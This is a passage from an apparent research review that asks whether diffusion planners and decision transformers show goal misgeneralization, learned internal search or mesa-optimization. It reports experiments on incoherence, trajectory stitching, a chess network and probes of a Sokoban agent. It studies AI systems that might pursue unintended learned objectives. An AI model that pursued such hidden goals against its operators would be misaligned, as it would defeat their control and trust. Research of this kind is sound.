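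The best-known recent evidence on incoherence comes from language models. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether these models, when they fail, consistently aim at the wrong thing or are inconsistent. They ran each task many times and divided the error into *bias*, the error of the average answer, and *variance*, the scatter around that average. Their measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of the error that comes from variance, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0.

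In tests of Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks such as science questions and programming, the models' errors became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. This was true even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, although that trend was noisy. Averaging several answers reduced the incoherence, but this doesn't work for actions that can't be undone.

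These results make consistent pursuit of a wrong goal look less likely in the models tested, all of which date from 2025. They don't show that more capable models behave more erratically in absolute terms. If a larger model reduces squared bias from 80 to 5 and variance from 20 to 10, its behaviour varies half as much, yet its error-incoherence rises from 20% to 67%.

The measure also differs from that of Douglas and colleagues. If a planner mistakenly started every card game with a heart, its choice of first card would have no variance but would still be a clear case of predictor-policy incoherence.

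One of Hägele and colleagues' experiments is closer to generative planning. They trained transformers of several sizes to predict the recorded steps of an optimizer, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each transformer then generated its own steps from a new starting point. Larger transformers got closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell much faster with size than their variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the transformers learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it over a long series of steps. The transformers were trained only on the optimizer's steps, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on their own successful runs would have made them more consistent.

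## How diffusion planners behave outside their training data

Retraining a planner on successful runs makes it better at handling the situations that occur in those runs. Both risk arguments also depend on the planner's goal and competence persisting in unfamiliar situations.

### Three outcomes in an unfamiliar maze

If the coin-maze robot is asked to reach the exit of a maze with a new layout, it might succeed, or it might fail in one of two ways. It might drive into walls or get stuck in a corner, which is a failure of competence. Or it might travel skilfully to the wrong place, such as the corner where most of the recorded mazes had their exit. Langosco and colleagues studied this second kind of failure in reinforcement learning in 2022, under the name *goal misgeneralization*. Hubinger and colleagues' robot that heads for red objects instead of doors would be another example.

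The robot shows the persistence that the risk arguments assume only if it reaches the exit or goes skilfully to the wrong place.

The possible outcomes depend partly on how the planner receives the request. Diffuser's program fixes the desired end state in the plan, so the network can't replace it with another. When such a planner fails in a new maze, the likely cause is a bad route. Goal misgeneralization is more likely when a learned component, such as a network that reads an instruction or predicts return, has to interpret the request. Decision transformers have to interpret a target return, and some hardly respond to it. Success in a new situation therefore means different things depending on whether the goal came from the network, a guidance signal or a search that engineers added.

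### Copying whole recordings

In theory, a diffusion network that fitted its training data perfectly could only reproduce it. Suppose a noisy plan x is one of N recorded trajectories τ₁, …, τ_N plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The guess at the clean trajectory with the lowest average squared error is a weighted average of the recordings:

τ̂(x) = Σ wᵢτᵢ, where wᵢ ∝ exp(−‖x − τᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

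As denoising proceeds, the noise level σ shrinks and the nearest recording gets nearly all the weight, so a network that fit its data perfectly would produce a copy of that recording. Any new plan therefore depends on the network making helpful errors in fitting its data.

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, tested how close a real robot comes to pure copying. They used a diffusion policy, which generates a short sequence of actions from camera images, carries it out, then repeats the process with new images. It is a comparison case rather than a planner of the kind described earlier, because it doesn't predict future states or accept a requested outcome. They trained it on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place but never inside a square in the middle of the workspace.

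The researchers measured copying by comparing each new action sequence with the two closest training sequences. A score of 1 means the robot exactly repeated a training sequence, and 0.5 means it moved halfway between the two. When the cup was midway between two training positions, the robot almost exactly repeated the movement for one of them. A policy that had learned how cup position relates to arm movement should have scored about 0.5. The robot also repeated training sequences when the cup moved through the empty square or out of the fixed camera's view. When the researchers replaced that camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog, the robot still repeated a recorded grasp.

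A policy that copies its training data can look robust. In the tests with distractors, the cup stayed in a training position, and the policy reproduced the correct training sequence in five of seven cases. An observer who saw only those five might mistake the copying for pursuit of the cup despite the distractors. He and colleagues also built a lookup table that finds the most similar training image and plays back its actions. It matched the diffusion policy on their small dataset and ran about 300 times faster.

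The tests used only small datasets. In a toy experiment, a large diffusion network trained on 20 points from the outline of a star reproduced those points, while the same kind of network trained on 100,000 points learned the whole outline. Robot datasets are usually closer to the 20-point case, with 50 to 200 demonstrations for a typical diffusion policy.

### What makes stitching possible

Diffuser's V-shaped paths show that some diffusion planners do more than copy their training data. Janner and colleagues attributed this to each denoising step making only neighbouring time steps consistent. *What Do You Need for Diverse Trajectory Composition in Diffusion Planning?* (Clark and Shkurti, 2025) found that Diffuser's standard U-Net doesn't have this property, because every part of the plan can affect every other part in a single step.

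They argue that stitching depends on two properties, locality and shift equivariance. Locality means that each state in the plan depends only on nearby states during a denoising step. Shift equivariance means that the network treats a piece of path the same way wherever it comes in the sequence.

The earlier junction example, where runs from A take the wrong turn and runs from B take the correct one, shows why both matter. If the weights in the formula above apply to whole trajectories, the planner has to copy one kind of run or the other, and neither leads from A to the goal. If they apply separately to each short stretch, the planner can copy an A run as far as the junction and a B run after it. But if the A runs reach the junction at step 10 and the B runs at step 4, a network whose output depends on the step number has been trained on the correct turn only at step 4 and may not produce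 it at step 10, whereas a shift-equivariant network can use the turn at either step.

A local network can still produce a plan that leads to a distant goal. If each state affects only its immediate neighbours in each denoising step, information about the last state of a six-state plan reaches the first after five steps.

Clark and Shkurti tested diffusion planners in a simulated grid of obstacles. They chose 11 pairs of start and goal points that no training trajectory connected, then generated 500 plans for each pair with both ends fixed. Their own network, Eq-Net, is a plain stack of small filters that slide along the sequence.

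| Network | Local | Shift-equivariant | Plans that reached the unseen goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard U-Net | No | No | None |
| U-Net trained on shifted copies of the data | No | Approximately | A few, for one pair only |
| Eq-Net with position labels | Yes | No | About 11% |
| Eq-Net | Yes | Yes | 83.3% |

This is the best evidence that a diffusion network can itself produce competent behavior in situations its recordings don't cover. The program set the goal by writing it into the last 25 states, but the network generated the route without a return predictor or search. The route changes when the goal does, as one would expect of a system that chooses actions for where they lead. However, the situations were only mildly unfamiliar, because the obstacles were the ones in the training data and only the combination of start and goal was new.

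More data and frequent replanning had a similar effect. A U-Net began to stitch without any change to its design when it had roughly 2,500 trajectories in a task of visiting points in order. Many robot datasets are smaller than that. Frequent replanning helped as long as the planner's input was only the current state, without the route that led there. This fits Brandfonbrener and colleagues' finding that the decision transformer failed at a similar turn because its input included the history. With the same computing budget, however, generating more plans with Eq-Net gave as much variety as replanning, or slightly more.

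*Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models* (2025) found that stitching also required a local network in flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models and likewise turn noise into trajectories. When information about the task reached all parts of the plan at once, the model reproduced whole training trajectories.

A diffusion planner's training objective doesn't determine whether it persists in new situations. Two networks trained with the same loss on the same recordings can behave completely differently because only one mixes information across the whole plan.

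### Longer routes from more data or added search

Another approach is to stitch trajectories before training. In *State-Covering Trajectory Stitching for Diffusion Planners*, Lee and Choi (2025) joined short recorded segments into longer, more varied trajectories without using any reward, then trained a diffusion planner on the extended data. The planner received the start and goal as inputs, and a separate controller carried out its plans.

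The average success rate of the same type of planner rose from 25.4% with the original training data to 96.8% with the extended data. In two tests in giant mazes, it rose from 0% to 100% and from 0% to 87%. When the planner never reached the goal, it was failing through incompetence, since nothing suggests that it was skilfully heading somewhere else. With the extended data it reached distant goals, but its training data then included long routes. The planner gained the competence it had lacked from the stitching program's data, and the operator still set its goal.

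The extended data contains journeys that no recorded robot made. A designer who inspected only the original recordings could therefore badly underestimate how far the planner can go, which matters for the claim that recordings keep a planner's behaviour normal.

Other systems join the pieces at run time. The model in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) trains only on short segments. Given a distant goal, it generates several overlapping, interdependent segments that form a long route. *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (2026) treats the complete route as the one that minimizes the total penalty for poorly fitting pieces, and reports the best success rates so far on a range of standard stitching tasks. In both systems, the network has learned which short movements are plausible, and the joining procedure makes them lead to the operator's goal.

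Zhou and colleagues' system separates goal-seeking from the network even more clearly. Its diffusion model supplies feasible steps by turning a vector of random noise into a state that the robot could reach soon. An optimizer does the goal-seeking by searching for a series of noise vectors whose resulting states lead to the goal. On navigation and block-pushing tasks with arbitrary goals, the system did 38.5% better than the policies and diffusion planners they compared it with, and 135% better than searching with an ordinary one-level dynamics model.

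The search also shows that a behaviour prior gives only limited protection. Ordinary sampling draws noise from a bell curve, and typical noise produces realistic states. An optimizer can choose noise that the bell curve would almost never produce. Zhou and colleagues found that this can lead to impossible jumps, so they penalized extreme noise values. Without a limit like this, a strong search can exploit a generative model's errors much as it exploits those of a conventional dynamics model.

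### New objectives and new obstacles

A planner can also face a kind of task that its training data did not include. In *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*, Jeon, Min and Park (2025) gave a maze robot the extra task of collecting gold that lay off the shortest route to its goal. The planner had learned from recordings in which the robot only travelled from a start to an end, and its plans tended to follow the familiar short route. Guidance could pull the plans toward the gold, but the best guidance strength depended on how far away the gold was. Weak guidance leaves the plan close to the usual route, while strong guidance can make it infeasible.

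Writing the gold's position into the middle of the plan, as Diffuser does with the final goal, often didn't help either. Some of the resulting routes made needless detours, and others were impossible to follow. These are failures of competence, because the planner isn't pursuing the shortest route instead of the gold, at least not in any sense beyond reproducing its data. The failures fit the view that a plan pushed too far from the data simply fails, although Jeon and colleagues weren't looking for plans that work and do harm.

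The proposed remedy adds a search. The program first generates a batch of plans and pushes them apart so that they cover very different routes. It then branches off from points along these plans, steers the branches toward high scores on a function written by the user, which sets the objective, and looks for the best result in the tree. This beat earlier methods at collecting gold, arranging blocks with a robot arm, and visiting several goals in a maze with a four-legged robot. The exploration came from the tree, and the network needed no retraining.

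New obstacles are a more favourable case. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Space Diffusion for Motion Planning*, trained a planner for a moving point and for an arm with seven joints, then added obstacles that were absent from the training data. A cost function C(τ) rises as a trajectory comes close to a collision, and the program weights trajectories by exp(−C(τ)). Diffuser uses the same formula with reward in place of −C(τ). The network proposes smooth paths between the two endpoints without any information about the new obstacles, and guidance from the cost function bends the paths around them.

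Guidance can change a plan more in some systems than in others. According to *Improving Trajectory Stitching with Flow Models*, an earlier planner of this type avoided obstacles mostly because its training data already accounted for them, and it made only small corrections at run time. The flow model could make large detours without such data. This difference matters whenever a goal requires unusual means, because a small correction can move a path around a crate but can't turn a trip to the exit into a trip to the charger.

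### Driving in unfamiliar places

The driving study *To Route or to Adapt?* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few tests with real maps. Its planner had a separate "expert", a small set of added weights, for each of four training locations. The researchers tested it on three new places in Japan: a research campus, a suburban district and an open park. The main measure was how far an eight-second plan strayed sideways from the line of the lane where the car started.

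The first attempt to improve the plans was to choose among the existing experts. The default was to always use the expert from the nearest training location, and its plans strayed by an average of 13.7 metres. None of eight methods for choosing an expert scene by scene did better, and six did significantly worse. Even a perfect choice, made with knowledge of the results, would have reduced that average by only 0.9 metres. When every candidate plan is poor, choosing among them can help only a little, however well the selection method represents the operator's goal.

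Choosing by the planner's own training reward was the worst method, with an average sideways distance of 26.6 metres. That reward favours forward progress, staying on the route, comfort and safety, and it often picked the expert from a controlled test site. If sideways distance is a fair measure, a reward that was good enough for training led to poor choices in new places. Goals could misgeneralize this way in planners that select by a score, because the selection can work perfectly while the score no longer tracks what the designers wanted.

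Fine-tuning worked much better. After training on 20 scenes from the suburban district and 200 from the training locations, the average fell to 6.9 metres, compared with 12.4 for the default on the same scenes. Perfect selection would have reached only about 11.3. The plans also improved in the other two places, although none of the new scenes came from there. Fine-tuning used the reward computed from maps and routes instead of recordings of good driving, so the gain is partly evidence about reinforcement learning.

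The default planner strayed by 31.9 metres in the park. In a less demanding repair, Li and colleagues retrained part of the planner on the old locations after rotating lanes by up to 45 degrees, bending them and deleting some lane edges. Combined with one of the experts, the repaired planner strayed by 11.1 metres in the park, and the rotations helped most. The default planner therefore seems to have depended on road layouts that its training locations had in common, which is a failure of competence.

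The measure has a serious weakness, because a car that stays still never strays from its lane. Two other adaptation methods scored well by producing plans in which the car hardly moved or plans that did not depend on the scene. In a separate test on the nuPlan driving benchmark, fine-tuning on several cities improved the plans for a new city by this measure but made the simulated car drive worse. So the 20 scenes improved the planner's plans, but nobody has yet shown that they improve its driving.

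In *ExecDiffuser*, Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between plans and driving in familiar conditions. Their planner generates up to eight candidate trajectories, and a selector chooses one for the car to follow. To score each candidate, they copied the simulator's state and ran every candidate for eight seconds. Better training of the generator raised the average score of the best available candidate from 90.33 to 91.36, but the average score of the selected candidate fell from 89.82 to 89.64. The selector, trained by imitation and left unchanged, was worse at picking the best candidate from the improved set.

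In such a system, the operator's goal affects the car mainly through the selector, so a more capable generator doesn't make the whole system pursue that goal more effectively. Pei and colleagues then trained the generator and selector on shared criteria, such as staying on the road and avoiding collisions. This raised the average score on the nuPlan tests to 85.6, compared with 81.6 for an earlier diffusion planner. On a benchmark of rare situations with complicated interactions, the new planner scored 38.4 and the earlier one 24.7. Those situations are also harder, so the drop isn't all due to unfamiliarity, but it suggests that competence still falls steeply outside ordinary driving.

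### A familiar task instead of the requested one

The most likely candidate for goal misgeneralization comes from Grislain and colleagues' robot arm, whose planner turns instructions into subgoal images. In one test, the instruction was to move a slider to the left, but the slider was already almost all the way there. The planner instead generated images of a different task, turning on a light.

Grislain and colleagues suggest that the training data had no example of this instruction with the slider in that position, and that the scene most resembled the usual starting point for turning on the light. This is a plausible conjecture about one example.

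A perfectly trained planner wouldn't make this mistake. Like a perfect decision transformer given a requested return, it would scale each plan's frequency by how well the plan fits the request. Nobody labels a recording of turning on the light "move the slider left", so that plan should have a probability close to zero, however common it is in such scenes. The program also used a strong guidance setting of 5 to increase the instruction's effect. The network must therefore have estimated incorrectly how well the plan fitted the instruction, so behavior common in such scenes determined the plan.

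This resembles goal misgeneralization in one respect, because the plan was a sensible way to do something nobody had asked for, and the goal came from the network's learned associations rather than from the operator. But the red-door robot goes to red objects across mazes, whereas this planner's mistaken task probably depends on which recordings the scene resembles. In another scene it might open a drawer. That would be a collection of habits rather than the consistent pursuit of one unintended outcome that Hubinger and colleagues worry about.

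The planner's other errors look more like incompetence. When told to push or rotate a block in a certain direction, it chose the right object but got the direction right only slightly more often than chance, with success rates of 50% to 60%. In one plan, blocks disappeared from the table. In another, the arm moved toward a blue block, which turned red in the last image, probably because the instruction mentioned a red one. The images in that plan satisfy the request, but no action could turn the blue block red.

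These errors are easier to explain by gaps in the training data than by a hidden goal. After three rounds of retraining on its own successes, the planner no longer made them in the same scenes. The retraining widened the range of starting situations, partly by beginning new attempts where earlier ones had ended. When Grislain and colleagues instead started every new attempt from the standard positions, one round of retraining nearly halved the share of runs that completed five instructions in a row, to 15.1%. Each completed task moves the scene further from the standard positions, and the planner's skill did not extend to those later scenes.

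A simple experiment could test the two explanations. Experimenters would collect many scenes where the planner turns on the light instead of following the instruction, then block the arm's usual path to the switch. If the planner found another way to the switch, and did so across different layouts, it would be pursuing the light in the sense the arguments require. If it produced the usual images, with the arm passing through the obstacle, it would only be repeating a familiar sequence. Another version would start with the light already on, so that the usual movement turned it off.

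## Is there a search for plans inside the trained network?

Blocking the robot arm's usual path to the light switch would give a clue about what its planner pursues, but behavioural tests can't show how the network arrives at its moves. The mesa-optimization argument depends on how it does so, because Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-optimizer as a trained network that itself searches for options that score well on an objective represented inside it.

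Finding a plan, a search or an objective inside a network doesn't establish the other two. A plan is internal activity that specifies later moves. A search builds possible plans and keeps the better ones. An objective is whatever the search ranks plans by, and it is the network's own if it came from training rather than from the operator's request. For example, a network that recalls a memorized route has a plan but didn't search for it. If a network searches for a route to whichever exit the operator names, its objective comes from the operator.

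### Is guided denoising itself a search?

Diffuser starts with noise and changes the whole plan in small steps, each of which shifts it toward a higher predicted return. The return network represents an objective very explicitly, so whether this loop fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer depends on whether gradually changing one plan counts as searching through possible plans.

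The main example of an optimizer in these alignment arguments is the training algorithm, which holds one set of weights and keeps adjusting it in whatever direction improves the score. Guided denoising is very similar, so anyone who accepts training as a search through weights should accept guided denoising as a search through plans.

Guided denoising is a search in the sense of the definition, though often a weak one. The argument against counting it as a search is that it doesn't head for the plan with the highest return. Suppose a plan is a single number x, the recordings form a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the predicted return is x. A return maximizer would raise x without limit, but guidance of strength 2 reweights the recordings by exp(2x), giving a bell curve of the same width around 2. However, a search doesn't have to find a maximum, and many ordinary search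 programs weigh a score against a penalty and make some random moves.

Without guidance, a plan's only "score" is its probability under the recordings. If that counted as an objective, any program that draws random numbers by gradual adjustment would count as an optimizer, so unguided denoising is better described as sampling.

Classifier-free guidance is harder to categorize. It computes the direction in which a plan would fit the request better, but not how well it already fits. For a perfectly trained network, this direction is the gradient of log p(request | plan), so a measure of fit is mathematically defined even though no part of the system outputs it. Hubinger and colleagues don't define "explicitly represented" precisely enough to settle this case.

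Even if guided denoising is a search, it isn't mesa-optimization, because engineers wrote the loop and decided what the return network should predict, just as they wrote the trajectory transformer's beam search. Diffuser's training doesn't evaluate the loop, since the loss measures a single noise estimate and not the final plan.

But part of the danger remains, because a learned return network can have errors that nobody intended, and guidance can then competently steer a robot to something the network overrates, like the shiny tile. The designers do know where this objective is and can test it, replace it or turn it off, whereas they would first have to find a mesa-optimizer's objective. Even with a hand-written loop, the denoising network could have learned to carry out a second search within a single step.

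### Chess without a search tree

In *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a network called DiffuSearch to look ahead in chess. Given a position, it generates its next move and a short continuation of later positions and moves. Discrete diffusion hides moves and board symbols instead of adding numerical noise to them, and the network fills them in over 20 rounds. The training moves come from Stockfish, a very strong chess program that searches explicitly. DiffuSearch plays only the first move it generates, and it doesn't take a desired outcome as input.

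All three learned players in this table trained on the same 10,000 games. The rating is Elo, the usual measure of chess strength.

| Player | Chose Stockfish's move | Puzzles solved | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that predicts only the next move | 22.1% | 3.95% | 1075 |
| Similar network with an explicit tree search | 27.3% | 6.85% | 1186 |
| DiffuSearch | 41.3% | 39.5% | 1728 |

DiffuSearch did much better than the tree search, but that search relied on position estimates from a network trained on the same small dataset. Stockfish's rating was 2689.

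Ye and colleagues describe the system as searching implicitly, through its attention layers and repeated denoising. One of their experiments casts doubt on that description. They replaced Stockfish's continuations in the training data with random moves, but paired each move with the position it actually leads to. The network still chose Stockfish's move 39.5% of the time. When the positions were random too, the figure fell to 22.7%, barely better than with no continuation.

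So about 90% of the improvement came without any examples of good continuations. A series of random moves shows how moves change the board, but almost nothing about whether the first move was good. Learning how moves change the board seems to have helped far more than seeing strong replies. The network could still use that knowledge to compare replies internally, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

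If there is a search, more of it probably happens within each denoising step than across steps. DiffuSearch did worse than the next-move network with one attention layer, did better with two, and kept improving as Ye and colleagues added more. Extra denoising steps helped only modestly. The continuations it generates are unreliable. By the fourth move, only about half were legal, though random guessing would produce a legal move 1.6% of the time.

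The results also give no sign that the network has an objective of its own. It was trained to reproduce what Stockfish would play, and adding estimates of each side's chance of winning to the training sequences brought no improvement.

Ye and colleagues didn't examine the network's internal activity. One way to examine it is with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict some property from that activity. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) uses probes to test whether the quality of a driving planner's final trajectory can be predicted before denoising has finished. A planner that compared routes internally would probably need information of this kind. But the paper warns that a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information.

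### Inside two small decision transformers

Much of what is known about the internals of decision transformers comes from two very small ones that Joseph Bloom trained on grid worlds in 2023. The first had one attention layer with two attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. Its only inputs were the requested return and the squares near the robot. The robot earned a reward for reaching a green square and lost 1 point for hitting a wall or one of several randomly moving obstacles.

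The requested value clearly affected the robot's behaviour. When asked for 0.9, it avoided obstacles and went to the green square. When asked for 0, it avoided both the obstacles and the green square. When asked for −1, it still stayed away from the green square but no longer avoided obstacles.

Bloom then disabled one part of the network at a time, a test called *ablation*. Without one of the heads, a robot asked for −1 entered the green square if it approached from above. Without the other head, a robot asked for 0.9 ran into obstacles. Disabling the layer after the heads made a robot asked for −1 enter the green square from the left. Different parts of the network therefore handled different directions of approach, so avoiding the green square was not a single goal applied everywhere. The network had mostly learned rules of the form "with this request and this object ahead, take this action",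 which is a very small example of Carlsmith's messy goal-directedness.

The robot was also bad at achieving low positive returns. The reward shrank with time, so a low return required it to reach the green square late. Bloom suggested that the random obstacles and a shortage of late arrivals in the recordings caused the failure. The shortage might explain it, but the obstacles alone don't, since a robot can still arrive at about the right time on average.

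This is weak evidence about larger planners. A single layer leaves little room for search. Bloom also simplified the network to make it easier to interpret, and regarded the analysis as a proof of concept.

The second network, MemoryDT, comes from *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (Bloom, 2023). It had three layers, received the last nine time steps, and was trained on a memory task. The robot starts next to a key or a ball, walks down a corridor, and must choose the matching object at the end. With a high request it goes to the matching object, and with a request of 0 it goes to the other one. As with the first network, the returns it achieved varied with whether the request was for success or failure, but not with how long success should take.

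MemoryDT follows a fixed routine with one decision, whether to turn left or right at the end of the corridor. When Bloom used the keyboard to turn the robot the wrong way, the network predicted, with one exception, that it would continue forward, although it had rated the other turn more likely a moment earlier. A network that checked where its route led should have turned back.

The exception looks more like planning. In one of the four possible arrangements of objects, a robot with a high request turns round, looks at the first object again and then goes to the correct one. The second look could be a way of gathering information, but it could equally well be a habit from the recordings, because two-thirds of them came from an agent whose moves were highly random and which sometimes had to recover from its own mistakes. The network also seems to have most of the information already, since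 when the request is for failure in the same arrangement, the robot turns toward the wrong object 88% of the time without a second look.

A follow-up, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, found how the network represents the first object. In the vectors that encode the robot's surroundings, one direction separates keys from balls wherever the robot might see that object. The researchers predicted that decoys could reverse this representation. If the first object was a key, they added two balls in other positions where the robot sometimes sees the first object. The decoys mostly affected the choice between left and right 80% to 90% as much as swapping the real object did. Changing the direction itself also affected the choice, and the decoys fooled a second network trained on the same data.

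So the network uses information about which object the robot saw, but that information is neither a plan nor a search. In one arrangement, reversing the information did not reverse the turn when the requested return was high, so the network had not fully learned the rule "go to the matching object". The researchers left for later work the question of how the network combines the object with the requested return.

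Later work has added little on these points. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (2024) mapped attention in a decision transformer variant that chooses several actions at once, and noted that decision transformers had fewer interpretability tools than language models. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) found relatively little interpretability research in robotics.

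### Goals inferred from the recordings

The best evidence of goals inside a trajectory model comes from Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They recorded agents that had to visit coloured places in a set order, some in a grid world and some controlling a simulated four-legged robot. They then trained networks to predict each action and the observation that followed. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for the agents' goals.

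The networks inferred the goals anyway. In the grid world, a simple probe of the network could predict which coloured place the recorded agent was heading for, and its predictions became more confident as the agent's movements gave more evidence.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether they could use these representations to control behaviour. They froze the network and trained a small adjustment to its internal activity for each coloured place. Applying the "blue" adjustment made the network produce all the movements needed to reach blue. By switching between adjustments, they got it to complete sequences that were longer than any in the recordings and visited the places in new orders. The adjustments worked best in the middle layers, but the probe could read the goal from the middle layers through to the last, so a goal can be readable in layers where changing it has little effect.

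This undermines the simplest version of the imitation view, that a planner only repeats familiar movements. To predict agents that pursue goals, the network learned to represent those goals and to produce long sequences of behaviour that serve them.

But the experimenters chose the order of the places. When the network acted without the adjustments, it reproduced sequences from the recordings, and random sampling completed one of the new tasks only about once in a million attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because it had so few successes to learn from. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a separate controller to choose the adjustments. The controller learned which places to visit, and the original network supplied the skills for reaching them. The goals that the probe read were also the recorded agents' goals, and nothing suggests that the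 network had a goal that would persist when it was given a different agent's recording.

### A comparison case: a network that does search

The clearest example of a learned search comes from a network that isn't a generative planner. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. The network learned to solve puzzles through reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game or a search routine.

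Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, call an agent a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to read, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction. The probes' combined outputs formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes were blocked at first but changed to a longer detour within the first few steps of a puzzle. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the routes became more accurate.

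To test whether the routes influence behaviour, they built puzzles with a short way and a long way to the same result, then altered the network's activity to mark the short way as unused. The player took the long way in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on which layer they altered. Random changes of similar size had the same effect in about 30% of trials. Attempts to redirect a box succeeded less often, in 56% to 81% of trials.

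Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same type. Its internal activity consists of 96 grids laid over the board, and 59 of them store future moves. A strong value on a square of the "right" grid, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. The network builds a route as follows:

1. It marks a few squares next to each box and each target.
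2. Small filters extend these marks one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a route and erase it.
4. If two routes from a box remain, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

Erasing what the 59 grids had stored from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 grids. The researchers also strengthened the filters that extend routes, which let the network solve a puzzle on a 40×40 board although it had trained only on 10×10 boards.

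This is good evidence of both a plan and a search. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and say it shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They argue that the values on the grids act much like a learned objective, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them and the higher value wins. This objective differs slightly from the training reward. The reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, but the values don't fall with the length of a route. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take a longer one.

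It is debatable whether the network explicitly represents its objective, since its preference for short routes is a side effect of how the search runs. Getting boxes to targets is a better candidate for an explicitly represented objective, and it matches the designers' objective.

The architecture of some diffusion planners might allow a similar mechanism. Eq-Net, the stitching network that Clark and Shkurti built, also applies small local filters repeatedly, and information spreads inward from both ends of its plan. That makes it a good place to look for a learned search, but it isn't evidence that one exists, because Eq-Net was trained to remove noise accurately, whereas the Sokoban network was rewarded for solving puzzles.

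### A comparison case: a language model in a grid world

Language models are more like generative planners than the Sokoban player is, because they also start by learning to continue recorded sequences. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved through text versions of small mazes.

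When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of the moves that took it off the best route, 75% went toward the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in its instructions.

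They then used probes to reconstruct the model's internal map of the maze. A probe with one hidden layer identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and its best guesses for the positions of the player and the goal were off by less than two squares on average. A simpler linear probe identified only 39% of the squares correctly on a medium-sized maze. On average, about 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. Many of the model's errors may therefore come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a weak pursuit of the goal.

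Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned in text and 66.5% of the time afterwards. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly at most 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. The model therefore represents a partial plan, mostly for the next move or two.

The evidence that the model uses the map is much weaker than for the Sokoban player. Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the positions where the probes read the map, did not change the model's moves. To change them, the researchers had to replace activity in all the layers at once, at the tokens for the maze or just before the answer. This shows that the maze description affects the model's choice, but not that the reconstructed map does. And because the goal came from the prompt, even a complete account of the map would be little evidence about an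 objective of the model's own.

### Why a world model isn't a goal

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves, without inspecting any network, that an agent competent at enough goals must have learned how its environment works. The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and outputs an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The proof also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent observes the state fully and can get from any state to any other, and that the environment's rules don't change.

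Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a maze robot sometimes slips on an icy square. An experimenter asks it to cross the ice 100 times and slip either at most 30 times or more than 30 times, using its first move to show which it is attempting. A competent robot attempts the more likely one, so its choice reveals whether it usually slips more than 30 times in 100 crossings. Repeating this with thresholds other than 30 narrows down the chance of slipping. If that chance is 0.5 and the robot does at least 90% as well as possible, the error in the estimate is at most 0.24 for goals with 11 subgoals and 0.07 for goals with 101.

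This result depends on the agent looking ahead, because Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. In a simulated environment with 20 states, they recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment from agents trained on random actions, even though those agents failed completely at some goals.

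The theorem's conclusion is unsurprising for many generative planners. Diffuser and the trajectory transformer learn to predict states, so they plainly contain some model of their environment. The theorem would be more informative about a decision transformer, which never predicts a state. But a standard decision transformer accepts only a target return, not a series of destinations, so it doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

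The theorem also can't show that an agent has a goal of its own. The experimenter supplies every goal, and the proof derives the model from those goals and the agent's choices. An agent that meets the conditions does equally well when asked to slip often and when asked to slip rarely, so we can't infer from its performance what it would do without either instruction.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent searches for plans. Richens and colleagues point out that it proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. An enormous table listing the best action for every goal and every history would satisfy the theorem. An experimenter could use the table's entries to work out the chance of slipping, even though an agent using the table would only be looking up answers.

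## Would these planners seek power or resources as means?

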